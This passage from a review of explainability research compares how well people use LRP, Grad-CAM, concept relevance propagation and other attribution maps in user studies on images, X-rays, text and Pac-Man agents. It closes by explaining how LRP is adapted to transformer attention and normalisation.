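| Wrong judgements about the six photographs | Lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
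| Insertion | Higher | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Entropy | Lower | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Sparseness | Disputable | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Sensitivity to small image changes | Lower | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

None of the differences in ratings was significant. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of class accuracy than guided backpropagation or LIME. It also led to fewer wrong judgements about individual photographs than LIME, but its lead over guided backpropagation could be due to chance. Guided backpropagation and LIME didn't differ significantly on either task.

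All three groups did poorly. Kares and colleagues used PyTorch's standard ResNet50, which labels about 76 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. If the six photographs in each trial were typical, a participant who always answered "correct" would have been wrong about 24 percent of the time, while the best group was wrong 37 percent of the time. The study had no group without maps, so we can't tell whether the maps led people to expect too many errors or whether they would have done so anyway.

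### Why guided backpropagation led on the metrics

Kares and colleagues report that guided backpropagation was best on four of the seven metrics, but it was probably best on five. They treat a low sparseness score as a sign of a concise map. However, Quantus, the software library they used for this metric, computes sparseness as a Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of a map's score. Guided backpropagation would then have the most concise maps by both entropy and sparseness.

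In the guided backpropagation group, people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had higher sparseness scores. Kares and colleagues drew the puzzling conclusion that more concise maps were harder to use. With the scale reversed, the result probably means that more concise maps were easier to use.

The study found other links between the metrics and people's estimates, not all in the expected direction. For guided backpropagation, people's estimates were more accurate for classes with better scores on deletion and on the share inside the box, but less accurate for classes with better monotonicity scores. These links rest on only 12 classes. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it probably overstates how reliable the links are. People's estimates for a class can be accurate simply because its true accuracy is close to what they would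 guess anyway.

### How this compares with the facial expressions

Guided backpropagation ranked first with people on facial expressions, but in this study it did no better than LIME and did worse than Grad-CAM on one of two tasks. The two results are compatible because guided backpropagation was the only method in both studies. Grad-CAM's better result also matches the revealed-pixel experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM did best throughout.

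Guided backpropagation may have lost its advantage because the tasks differed. Outlines help people recognise a face from a few pixels, but Kares and colleagues showed the complete photograph above each map, so the outlines added no information about the object. Participants still had to judge how the network would handle other photographs. This supports the view that guided backpropagation did best on the faces because it recovers the image.

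The difference in display may also have favoured Grad-CAM, because viewers of guided backpropagation had to match an isolated map with the picture above it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed people Grad-CAM maps drawn as heatmaps, contour lines or simple masks and asked whether each map matched the object in the photograph. The answers depended on the drawing style. People were also more willing to accept a map that extended beyond the object's edges than one that covered too little of it, which could help a coarse method like Grad-CAM.

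Kares and colleagues argue that the background image may have little effect, because satisfaction and trust didn't differ between the groups. This is weak evidence, because the groups' ratings didn't differ even though their performance did. Showing guided backpropagation over a faint copy of the photograph would be a better test.

### Ratings of gradient maps after different training

People's opinion of a gradient map can depend heavily on how the network was trained. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 graduate students plain gradient maps from three versions of a network. The first was trained normally. The second was trained adversarially, on images altered slightly to make it fail. The third was also trained adversarially, with an added step that blurs the network's early activations. The students rated maps for 20 small pictures of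 clothes, animals and vehicles from 1 to 5.

| Training | Enough information to understand the decision | Trust in the classification | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

The students trusted the classifications more when the maps came from the less accurate networks. They described the ordinary maps as too noisy, which suggests they judged the classifier partly by how its map looked. Bhusal and colleagues didn't ask the students to predict the network's output, so the higher ratings don't show that the students understood it better.

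The large differences in ratings also contrast with the nearly equal ratings in Kares and colleagues' experiment. Bhusal and colleagues' participants rated all three kinds of map, so they could notice that one was noisier than another, while each of Kares and colleagues' participants saw only one method.

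## Detecting a planted flaw with LRP and other maps

The best-known argument for LRP is that it can expose a classifier that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. The standard example is a horse classifier that relied on a photographer's watermark. The researchers who discovered that flaw were experts in LRP. When ordinary people used LRP maps to look for a similar flaw, they did only slightly better than guessing, even though they knew what the flaw was.

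### The horse classifier and its watermark

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC photographs, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, which is an older kind of model for which LRP also has rules. Both recognised horses very accurately, but for some photographs the neural network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

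The researchers then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse", while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". The researchers used the map to choose what to edit, but it was the edits that proved the classifier relied on the tag.

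Such classifiers are often called "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face.

The neural network had a flaw too. It had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that the researchers had added to make those photographs square. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected LRP maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), a program that shrinks LRP maps to a common size and groups similar ones for a person to check. For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy sorted the horse photographs into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding scenery.

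People looking at individual maps therefore found one flaw and missed another, although several of them had helped to develop LRP.

### Watermarks that a classifier has not learned to use

A map that highlights a watermark doesn't show that the classifier relies on it unless the watermark would stay dark in the map of a classifier that ignores it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026) with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some networks on photographs in which 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. For other networks, half of each class had the watermark, so it didn't help tell cats from dogs. A third set saw no watermarks in training.

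The first set did learn the shortcut. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when watermarks became equally common on cats and dogs. The maps barely reflected this. Clark and colleagues tried DeconvNet, Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. All five gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average score, however the network had been trained. Among networks that had seen watermarks in training, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 61 to 70 percent of the variation in the area's score, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained 2 or 3 percent. LRP-αβ gave visibly higher scores to watermarks that the network had learned to use, but the difference was small.

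The researchers also inverted the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The photographs looked the same to a person, and networks retrained on them were about as accurate, but LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less relevance than the same area without a watermark. We would expect this from a method so close to gradient×input, because the inversion changed the bright watermark's values from high to low. LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

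The experiment may understate what a viewer could learn from LRP, because Clark and colleagues dropped the signs of the scores. The watermark's relevance for "dog" should be mostly positive in a network that treats it as evidence for "dog", but might be a mix of positive and negative in a network that ignores it. A map with one colour for each sign could show this difference.

Some of the watermark highlighting may also have been accurate. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test photographs had one (an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.90), so the unfamiliar mark affected their outputs. A faithful map should show that effect, even though the network had learned no shortcut. This explanation is less convincing for the networks trained with equal numbers of watermarked cats and dogs, because watermarks hardly affected their accuracy, yet the maps still highlighted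 the watermarks.

The horse result still holds because it is based on the edited photographs. In addition, the neural network's map highlighted the horse in the same photographs, so the maps don't highlight the tag for every classifier. But a highlighted watermark on its own is weak evidence that a classifier has learned to use it.

### Concept relevance propagation

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced an extension of LRP, concept relevance propagation (CRP), and compared it with ordinary maps in an experiment on people. CRP splits an LRP map into separate maps for the patterns a network detects. It treats each channel of a layer (the outputs of one filter across the whole image) as a concept, such as "fur" or "eye". To map one concept, CRP runs LRP from the output back to that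 layer, sets the relevance of all the other channels to zero, and continues back to the pixels.

The small network from earlier sections shows the effect. Under LRP-0, keeping only the relevance of h2 gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 4. Keeping only the relevance of h1 gives them −3 and 2. Adding these gives the ordinary LRP-0 scores of −1 and 6, which don't show that x1 counted for the output through h2 and against it through h1.

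CRP pairs a channel's map with example images that show what the channel detects. These are the images in which the channel received the most relevance, cropped or masked to show the relevant part. They address the complaint that attribution maps show "where" but not "what".

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to study a watermark on an ImageNet photograph of a safe. They switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and found that these filters helped the network recognise the safe but weren't decisive. One of the filters also responded to similar watermarks on photographs of whistles and mops. It had legitimate uses for other classes, such as detecting a puma's whiskers or the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it could have done harm.

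### Judging whether a border mattered

Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on ImageNet photographs. They planted the flaw in one by adding a thick black border to training photographs from 30 randomly chosen classes. For the other, they added the border to every training photograph, so it carried no information about the class. As a check, they cropped the border off the test images, which lowered the logit by an average of 31.2 percent in the flawed network and 0.3 percent in the sound one.

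The participants were 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 for each of five methods. Everyone knew about the border. Each person saw explanations for 14 photographs, seven from each network, and answered whether the border had affected each prediction. Guessing would be right half the time. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation on ten-point scales. All the photographs had borders, so the photograph alone didn't reveal the answer.

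In the table, the true-positive rate is how often people said "yes" when the border had mattered, and the true-negative rate is how often they said "no" when it hadn't. The approximate rates for LRP and SHAP are calculated from their published accuracy and F1 scores. For the other three methods, the same calculation comes within half a point of the published rates.

| Method | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
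|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | about 69% | about 48% | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | about 70% | about 44% | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

People using LRP averaged 7.9 correct answers out of 14 (56%), while guessing would give 7 (50%). The standard error of LRP's accuracy was 2.9 percentage points, so its accuracy was a little more than two standard errors above guessing. LRP scored lower than Grad-CAM and SHAP and higher than Integrated Gradients, but these differences could be due to chance.

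LRP's main problem was false alarms. People said the border mattered in about 70 percent of the cases where it did, but also in about 56 percent of the cases where it didn't. This fits the watermark results from 2026, since a black border is a conspicuous edge. Achtibat and colleagues also noticed that some maps put disproportionate relevance on the border even for the sound network. The border was 9 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image, so it covered about 15 percent of the area. Participants therefore had to decide how much relevance on the border was too much, which they couldn't determine from a single map.

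The maps came from a composite of LRP-ε, z⁺ and the flat rule. Dawoud and colleagues used the same combination, and people in their study recognised 84 percent of objects from revealed pixels. A poor choice of LRP rule is therefore harder to blame here than in some earlier studies. Maps that are good for naming an object can evidently be poor for judging whether something outside it affected the classifier.

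### The clearest maps were among the least useful

People rated LRP and Integrated Gradients as the clearest explanations and CRP as the least clear, although CRP users were by far the most accurate. Among the four ordinary methods, the clarity ranking was almost the reverse of the accuracy ranking. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since the Integrated Gradients group was the most confident but did no better than chance.

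Achtibat and colleagues suggest that CRP's extra information may have overwhelmed some participants. A fine-grained LRP map is a single picture with sharp outlines, and people can find it clear even if they can't answer the question. Each participant saw only one method, so the ratings don't show which explanation people would choose after trying several. They do show that a company could easily pick the wrong tool if it chose by asking its users which maps were clear.

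### How much of CRP's lead comes from CRP

CRP's lead of 17 percentage points over Grad-CAM is large, but the groups differed in more than the method of computing maps. The CRP group saw the four most relevant concepts, each with its own map, a masked copy of the photograph, example images and a suggested name. A program proposed the names, and the researchers refined some. The other groups got no words. If a name mentioned a frame or an edge, a participant could have answered from the name alone.

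Two more groups would help separate these effects, one given ordinary LRP maps plus example images and one given only the concept names. Without them, the experiment shows that CRP as a whole works better than a single map, but not which part of it helps.

The researchers were also testing their own method, and they write that they chose 25 people per group so that CRP's advantage in accuracy would be significant. If they chose that number after seeing some of the results, the reported p-values (all below 0.0008) are too low. An independent replication would be more useful than a larger version of the same study.

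The experiment included neither the plain gradient nor guided backpropagation, so it can't test the ranking from the study of facial expressions.

### Looking for a flaw that nobody has mentioned

Participants in the border experiment had an easier job than someone checking a new classifier, who doesn't know what might be wrong with it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied the harder problem with 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. All the participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real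 connection to it.

The study compared three kinds of explanation with a control group that saw only predictions:

- SmoothGrad was the only attribution map.
- TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.
- Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected the result for a new image.

The table gives the median ratings.

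| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the flawed model without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know the signal in advance.

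People who had no warning gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation, so the maps seem to have made them more cautious. But they might have rated it lower because they disliked the look of the maps, not because they had found the flaw. SmoothGrad also helped people predict the outputs of the biased husky and wolf classifier, in an experiment that showed them many of its mistakes.

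The study on people didn't include LRP, the plain gradient or guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues tested the plain gradient and guided backpropagation only by computer, along with SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They trained flawed networks to associate a small text tag with one class, then measured how similar each method's maps were to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. They repeated the comparison for sound networks that didn't use the tag, for which a high score is a false alarm.

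| Method | Hand X-rays, flawed network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, flawed network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag best, but it also raised the strongest false alarms. This is consistent with the fact that its maps hardly change when researchers randomise the network's upper layers. On the dogs, the gradient maps of the network without the flaw looked more like the ideal "tag" map than the flawed network's did. SmoothGrad's scores for the two networks were nearly equal, which may be one reason its maps didn't help people reject the flawed dog classifier.

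All four methods failed when the spurious signal was a blurred background instead of a tag. Their similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. A blur has no sharp edges to highlight, and even with an accurate map of the background, a viewer couldn't tell that the blur was what mattered.

A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on detecting unknown flaws. Its subtitle is more hopeful, stating that some of them "may be effective". Such a score can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but people still have to notice it.

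They also have to look at photographs that contain a tag, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. If a fifth of the horse photographs have tags, someone who checks ten at random has an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one. If only one photograph in a hundred had a tag, the chance would be about 10 percent. Programs such as SpRAy can help by searching the maps of a whole collection, but a person must still recognise that a group of similar maps indicates a flaw, and then edit some photographs to check.

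## LRP in user studies on X-rays, text and video games

Most of the experiments described so far used photographs of things anyone can name. Researchers have also shown LRP explanations to people trying to understand a pneumonia classifier, a text classifier and programs that play Pac-Man. LRP did well on a few of these tasks, but it came last on one and made little difference on others.

### Predicting a pneumonia classifier

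Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared LRP and LIME with counterfactual images in *GANterfactual*. A counterfactual image is the input changed as little as possible so that the classifier labels it differently. For a chest X-ray, it shows the same chest with clearer lungs if the original was classified as pneumonia, or cloudier lungs if it was classified as healthy.

To produce these images, the researchers trained one network to turn X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays of pneumonia, and another to do the reverse. The altered X-rays had to look real, allow the other network to recover the originals, and change the classifier's answer. On new X-rays, 94.7 percent of the altered versions changed the answer, compared with 37.8 percent when the researchers left out that requirement.

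The 118 participants came from an online work platform, and only eight had experience in health care. Each saw one kind of explanation for 12 X-rays, with a slider that faded the explanation in over the X-ray. Participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's, and then learned its actual answer. The classifier was wrong about half of these X-rays.

The LRP maps used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and α1β0 in the convolutional layers. They showed only positive relevance because people in a pilot study found the negative scores confusing.

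The table shows how far the counterfactual group was ahead of the other two groups, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Measure | Lead over LRP | Lead over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Correct description of the classifier's reasoning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | Not significant |

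The counterfactual group's lead over the LRP group in predictions is very large. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the counterfactual group would predict better than a randomly chosen person from the LRP group about 85 percent of the time. The LRP and LIME groups had similar scores for predictions and satisfaction. People who used LRP also reported more anger and less relaxation than people who used counterfactuals.

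However, participants could see the explanation of the X-ray they were judging, and a counterfactual almost reveals the classifier's prediction. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier must have predicted pneumonia. Participants learned the right answer after each X-ray, so they could have worked this out within a few rounds without learning anything about how the classifier works. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing people on images without explanations.

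The LRP maps gave no such clue. Mertes and colleagues point out that clear and cloudy lungs are in the same place, so a map highlights similar areas for either answer. The α1β0 rule probably made this worse, since its maps hardly depend on the class. A signed map always computed from the "pneumonia" output might have revealed the answer too, as the blue LRP maps did in Alqaraawi's experiment.

The written descriptions are better evidence that people learned something. After the last X-ray, participants wrote what they thought the classifier relied on and earned points for mentioning cloudiness or clarity. People in the LRP and LIME groups often named organs or regions instead, such as the abdomen or the spine. This fits the complaint that maps show "where" but not "what". But the researchers scored the answers on the assumption that the classifier relied on cloudiness, as its training labels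 would suggest, and didn't check whether it also used the abdomen.

Higher trust isn't clearly a good result either, because the classifier was wrong about half of the X-rays. The LIME group trusted it about as much as the counterfactual group did, but predicted its decisions far less accurately. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether LRP helped.

### Explaining a text classifier with words and phrases

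LRP gives each word in a text a relevance score, and the display highlights the words with the highest scores. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested LRP-ε this way on a convolutional network in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*. They also tested phrases of two to four words, ranked by the sum of their words' scores. They used random words and random phrases as controls.

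One version of the network sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. Another sorted the abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. The 367 people who judged the reviews were crowd workers, while the 121 who judged the abstracts were graduates and postgraduate students in technical subjects. They did three tasks:

- To spot the worse model, people saw a text with the top three words or phrases highlighted for each of two networks, and chose the more reasonable network. One of the two was less accurate because of poorer training.
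- To judge how well an explanation justified a prediction, people saw only the top three words or phrases and guessed the class. They scored points for matching the network's answer, even if it was wrong.
- To help with an uncertain case, people saw the network's probabilities and the top evidence for and against its answer. They then guessed the true class without seeing the text.

A confident answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and an unsure answer scored 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong. Each score in the table is an average over 100 texts, half of which the network had misclassified.

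| Method | Worse model, reviews | Worse model, abstracts | Justification, reviews | Justification, abstracts | Uncertain case, reviews | Uncertain case, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
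| LIME, words | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM for text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Rank of LRP phrases | 9th | 1st | 4th | 4th | 2nd | 1st |

On reviews, no method was significantly better than the random controls at helping people spot the worse model. On abstracts, LRP phrases scored highest and significantly beat both random controls. Their advantage came mainly from abstracts that both networks had classified correctly. But their score of 0.12 was only slightly above the zero expected from guessing.

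LRP did much worse than LIME at justifying predictions. The gap was widest for reviews that the network misclassified, where LIME scored 0.64, random phrases 0.12 and LRP phrases 0.08. This may be because LRP started from the class's logit, so a word that raised the logits of both classes could rank high without favouring either. LIME uses the probability, which changes only if a word favours one class over the other. This can't be the only reason, though, because the text version of Grad-CAM also uses the logit and did almost as well as LIME.

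For uncertain cases, LRP phrases did best on abstracts, but only because of the abstracts the network had classified correctly. They scored 0.60 on these, significantly more than random phrases (0.29) and random words (0.32), but did no better than random phrases on the misclassified ones. On reviews, LRP phrases came second, but no method was significantly better than random words.

One success shows how LRP could help without explaining the network well. The network classified an abstract as probably about physics, and LRP marked "derive policy gradients" as evidence for this. The reader recognised the phrase as computer science and confidently chose the right class. The phrase helped by showing what the text was about, much as the outlines of a mouth and eyebrows may have helped people in the experiment on faces.

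Showing phrases instead of single words improved LRP's score in five of the six columns. On abstracts, LRP's single words were slightly worse than random phrases at justifying predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend always showing LRP's words in context.

### Understanding programs that play Pac-Man

A game-playing program, or agent, makes thousands of decisions, so someone has to choose which to explain. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether LRP maps add anything to a well-chosen summary of an agent's play. They trained three agents with different rewards. One pursued the ordinary game score, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third lost points whenever a ghost caught it.

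The 133 participants watched a summary of five short clips for each agent. For half of the participants, a program chose moments when the decision mattered most, meaning the agent rated its best action far above the second-best one. The program also skipped near-duplicates. The other participants saw moments chosen at random. About half of each group saw LRP maps in green over the video, and the rest saw the plain video.

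The maps used LRP-argmax, a variant the researchers had designed to highlight fewer things. It applies the z⁺ rule in the fully connected layers. In the convolutional layers below, each neuron passes all its relevance to the input that contributed most, and the z⁺ rule then spreads the relevance over the pixels.

Participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining or losing points for their choices, and described the strategy in words. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. The "better agent" column shows how often they picked the agent with the higher average score. Guessing would be right half the time.

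| Moments in the summary | LRP maps | Score for important objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of moments made a clear difference, but the maps didn't significantly improve either result. Scores were almost the same with and without maps when people saw important moments. With random moments, maps may have helped people choose the better agent (p = 0.062), but people who saw maps did worse at naming the important objects.

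When people saw important moments, maps also seemed to improve their written descriptions of the agents. The average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. These p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

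One reason may be that LRP-argmax maps show little about why an agent chose one action over another. Huber and colleagues randomised the network's weights layer by layer and found that the maps depended little on the fully connected layers, which turn what the agent detects into a choice of action. They conclude that the maps don't distinguish between actions such as "left" and "right".

The maps were also hard to read in a moving video. People mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. In pilot studies, some people took highlighting spread over a wide area as a sign of a good agent that considered more information. The researchers thought it meant the agent hadn't yet learned what was important.

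Maps can be more informative about an agent when it has an obvious flaw. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), people watched two agents play Breakout, one of which had learned to rely on extra "hint" pixels. Before seeing maps, 67.7 percent thought this agent mainly used the ball. After seeing them, the same percentage said it used the hint pixels. These maps came from altering parts of the picture, not from LRP, and the same people watched the videos twice. Still, because the hint pixels have no legitimate role in the game, the result suggests that maps work better for finding a suspicious object than for understanding a strategy.

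### Whether experts get more from LRP

Doctors know what a diseased organ looks like, so a map of the image regions that influenced a prediction might tell them more than it tells a layperson. The evidence so far consists mostly of ratings. Attribution maps were the most common explanations in the studies covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, and clinicians generally rated them favourably. But the same review describes the neurosurgeons whose accuracy barely improved when SmoothGrad maps were shown with a prediction.

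One medical study compared all three methods that Biessmann and Refiano tested on faces. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, Singh, Balaji and colleagues (2020) showed maps of 60 retinal scans to ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists. The network detected three eye diseases with 99.3 percent accuracy. The clinicians rated each map from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully relevant), and the researchers adjusted the ratings for differences between strict and lenient raters.

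| Method | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 3.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.29 |
| SHAP, two versions | 3.26 and 3.23 |
| LRP-ε | 2.50 |
| LRP-0 | 2.50 |
| Gradient×input | 2.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.47 |
| Gradient | 2.44 |
| DeconvNet | 2.32 |
| Occlusion | 1.71 |

Guided backpropagation ranks above LRP and LRP above the gradient, as with the faces, but LRP's lead over the gradient is tiny. We would expect the equal ratings for LRP-0, LRP-ε and gradient×input, since the three give nearly the same scores in ReLU networks.

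Deep Taylor decomposition, which ranked first, also partly counts as LRP because it leads to the α1β0 rule. The choice of rule therefore moved LRP from the middle of the list to first place. The display may explain some of this difference, since deep Taylor maps show only positive evidence, while the other LRP maps included negative scores in blue, which some clinicians found distracting.

The clinicians preferred deep Taylor because its maps covered more of the diseased area. They were judging whether the maps matched the disease, not whether they matched the network's reasoning. Most of the methods mainly marked the boundaries of the diseased area, and Singh and colleagues warn that guided backpropagation acts as an edge detector. Nobody had to make a diagnosis or predict the network's answer, so we can't tell from the ratings which map is most useful.

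Doctors also disagree about how much information they want. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, asked five experienced gastroenterologists about explanations of a network that detects abnormalities in images of the gut. Three liked the Grad-CAM maps, but only two liked the maps from concept relevance propagation (CRP), the extension of LRP. Several thought the extra information could be a barrier in the clinic, where explanations need to be simple. In the experiment on image borders, people answered most accurately with CRP but rated it lowest for clarity, so the doctors' reluctance doesn't mean CRP would help them less.

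*Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that ophthalmologists graded diabetic eye disease more accurately with a network's predictions and maps from Integrated Gradients, a close relative of LRP-ε, than with the predictions alone. However, assistance from the network made them less accurate for patients without the disease.

Knowledge of AI may matter more than knowledge of the subject. In the Pac-Man study, 19 participants had taken a course in AI or done research in it. Among those who compared agents after seeing important moments, the four with maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of 3, and the five without maps averaged 1.6. Maps made almost no difference to participants as a whole. These groups are so small that two more wrong answers would have lowered the average with maps to 2.0.

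The type of data doesn't have a consistent effect either. LRP phrases scored higher on scientific abstracts than on reviews in all three tasks, but the people who judged the abstracts also had more relevant education. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think the abstracts are easier to classify because single keywords often identify the subject, whereas many reviews mention both good and bad points. A study that gave the same texts to experts and laypeople could separate the effect of expertise from that of the material.

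## LRP for transformers and language models

Most of the user studies described so far used convolutional networks, but current language models and many image classifiers are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or patches of an image) and represents each token as a list of numbers. LRP's basic rule assumes that a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Two parts of a transformer, attention and normalisation, don't work that way, so the rule does not conserve relevance.

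### Why attention and normalisation lose relevance

Attention lets one token gather information from others. The model computes a query for the gathering token, and a key and a value for each of the others. It takes the dot product of the query and each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, multiplies each value by its weight, and adds up the results. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so attention multiplies two input-dependent quantities.

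Suppose the query is 1, the keys of two tokens are 1.1 and 0, and their values are 4 and 8. (Real models use a long list of numbers for each of these.) The scores are 1.1 and 0, softmax turns them into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 3 + 2 = 5.

Since LRP-0 equals gradient×input in ReLU networks, gradient×input is a natural rule to try first. It gives the two values scores of 3 and 2, which already add up to the whole output of 5. But the first key and the query also get scores, because raising either one shifts attention towards the first token, which lowers the output since that token's value is below 5. Each gets −0.82, so the scores add up to 3.35 instead of 5. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that the size of this gap depends on how the attention scores vary together with the values.

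Normalisation causes a bigger problem. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the activations doesn't change the result. For example, 1 and 5 become −1 and 1, and so do 2 and 10. Gradient×input scores add up to the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion. That rate is zero here, so no total relevance passes through the layer. In practice, LayerNorm adds a tiny constant to the variance. If the constant is 0.000001 and the variance is 1, about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

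### Holding the weights and statistics fixed

Ali and colleagues fix both layers by treating the factors that cause the problem as constants when they compute the explanation. In attention, the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 then act like the fixed weights of an ordinary layer, so the two values receive relevance of 3 and 2, and the query and keys receive none.

LRP treats the standard deviation in LayerNorm as a constant. For activations of 1 and 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the second output is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Because the mean depends on both inputs, the 5 contributes 1.25 to this output and the 1 contributes −0.25. These contributions add up to the output, as LRP requires.

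To do this, programmers mark the attention weights and standard deviations as constants in the code and run gradient×input, so they don't have to write new propagation rules. The method, which later papers call CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), is therefore gradient×input applied to a simplified version of the model.

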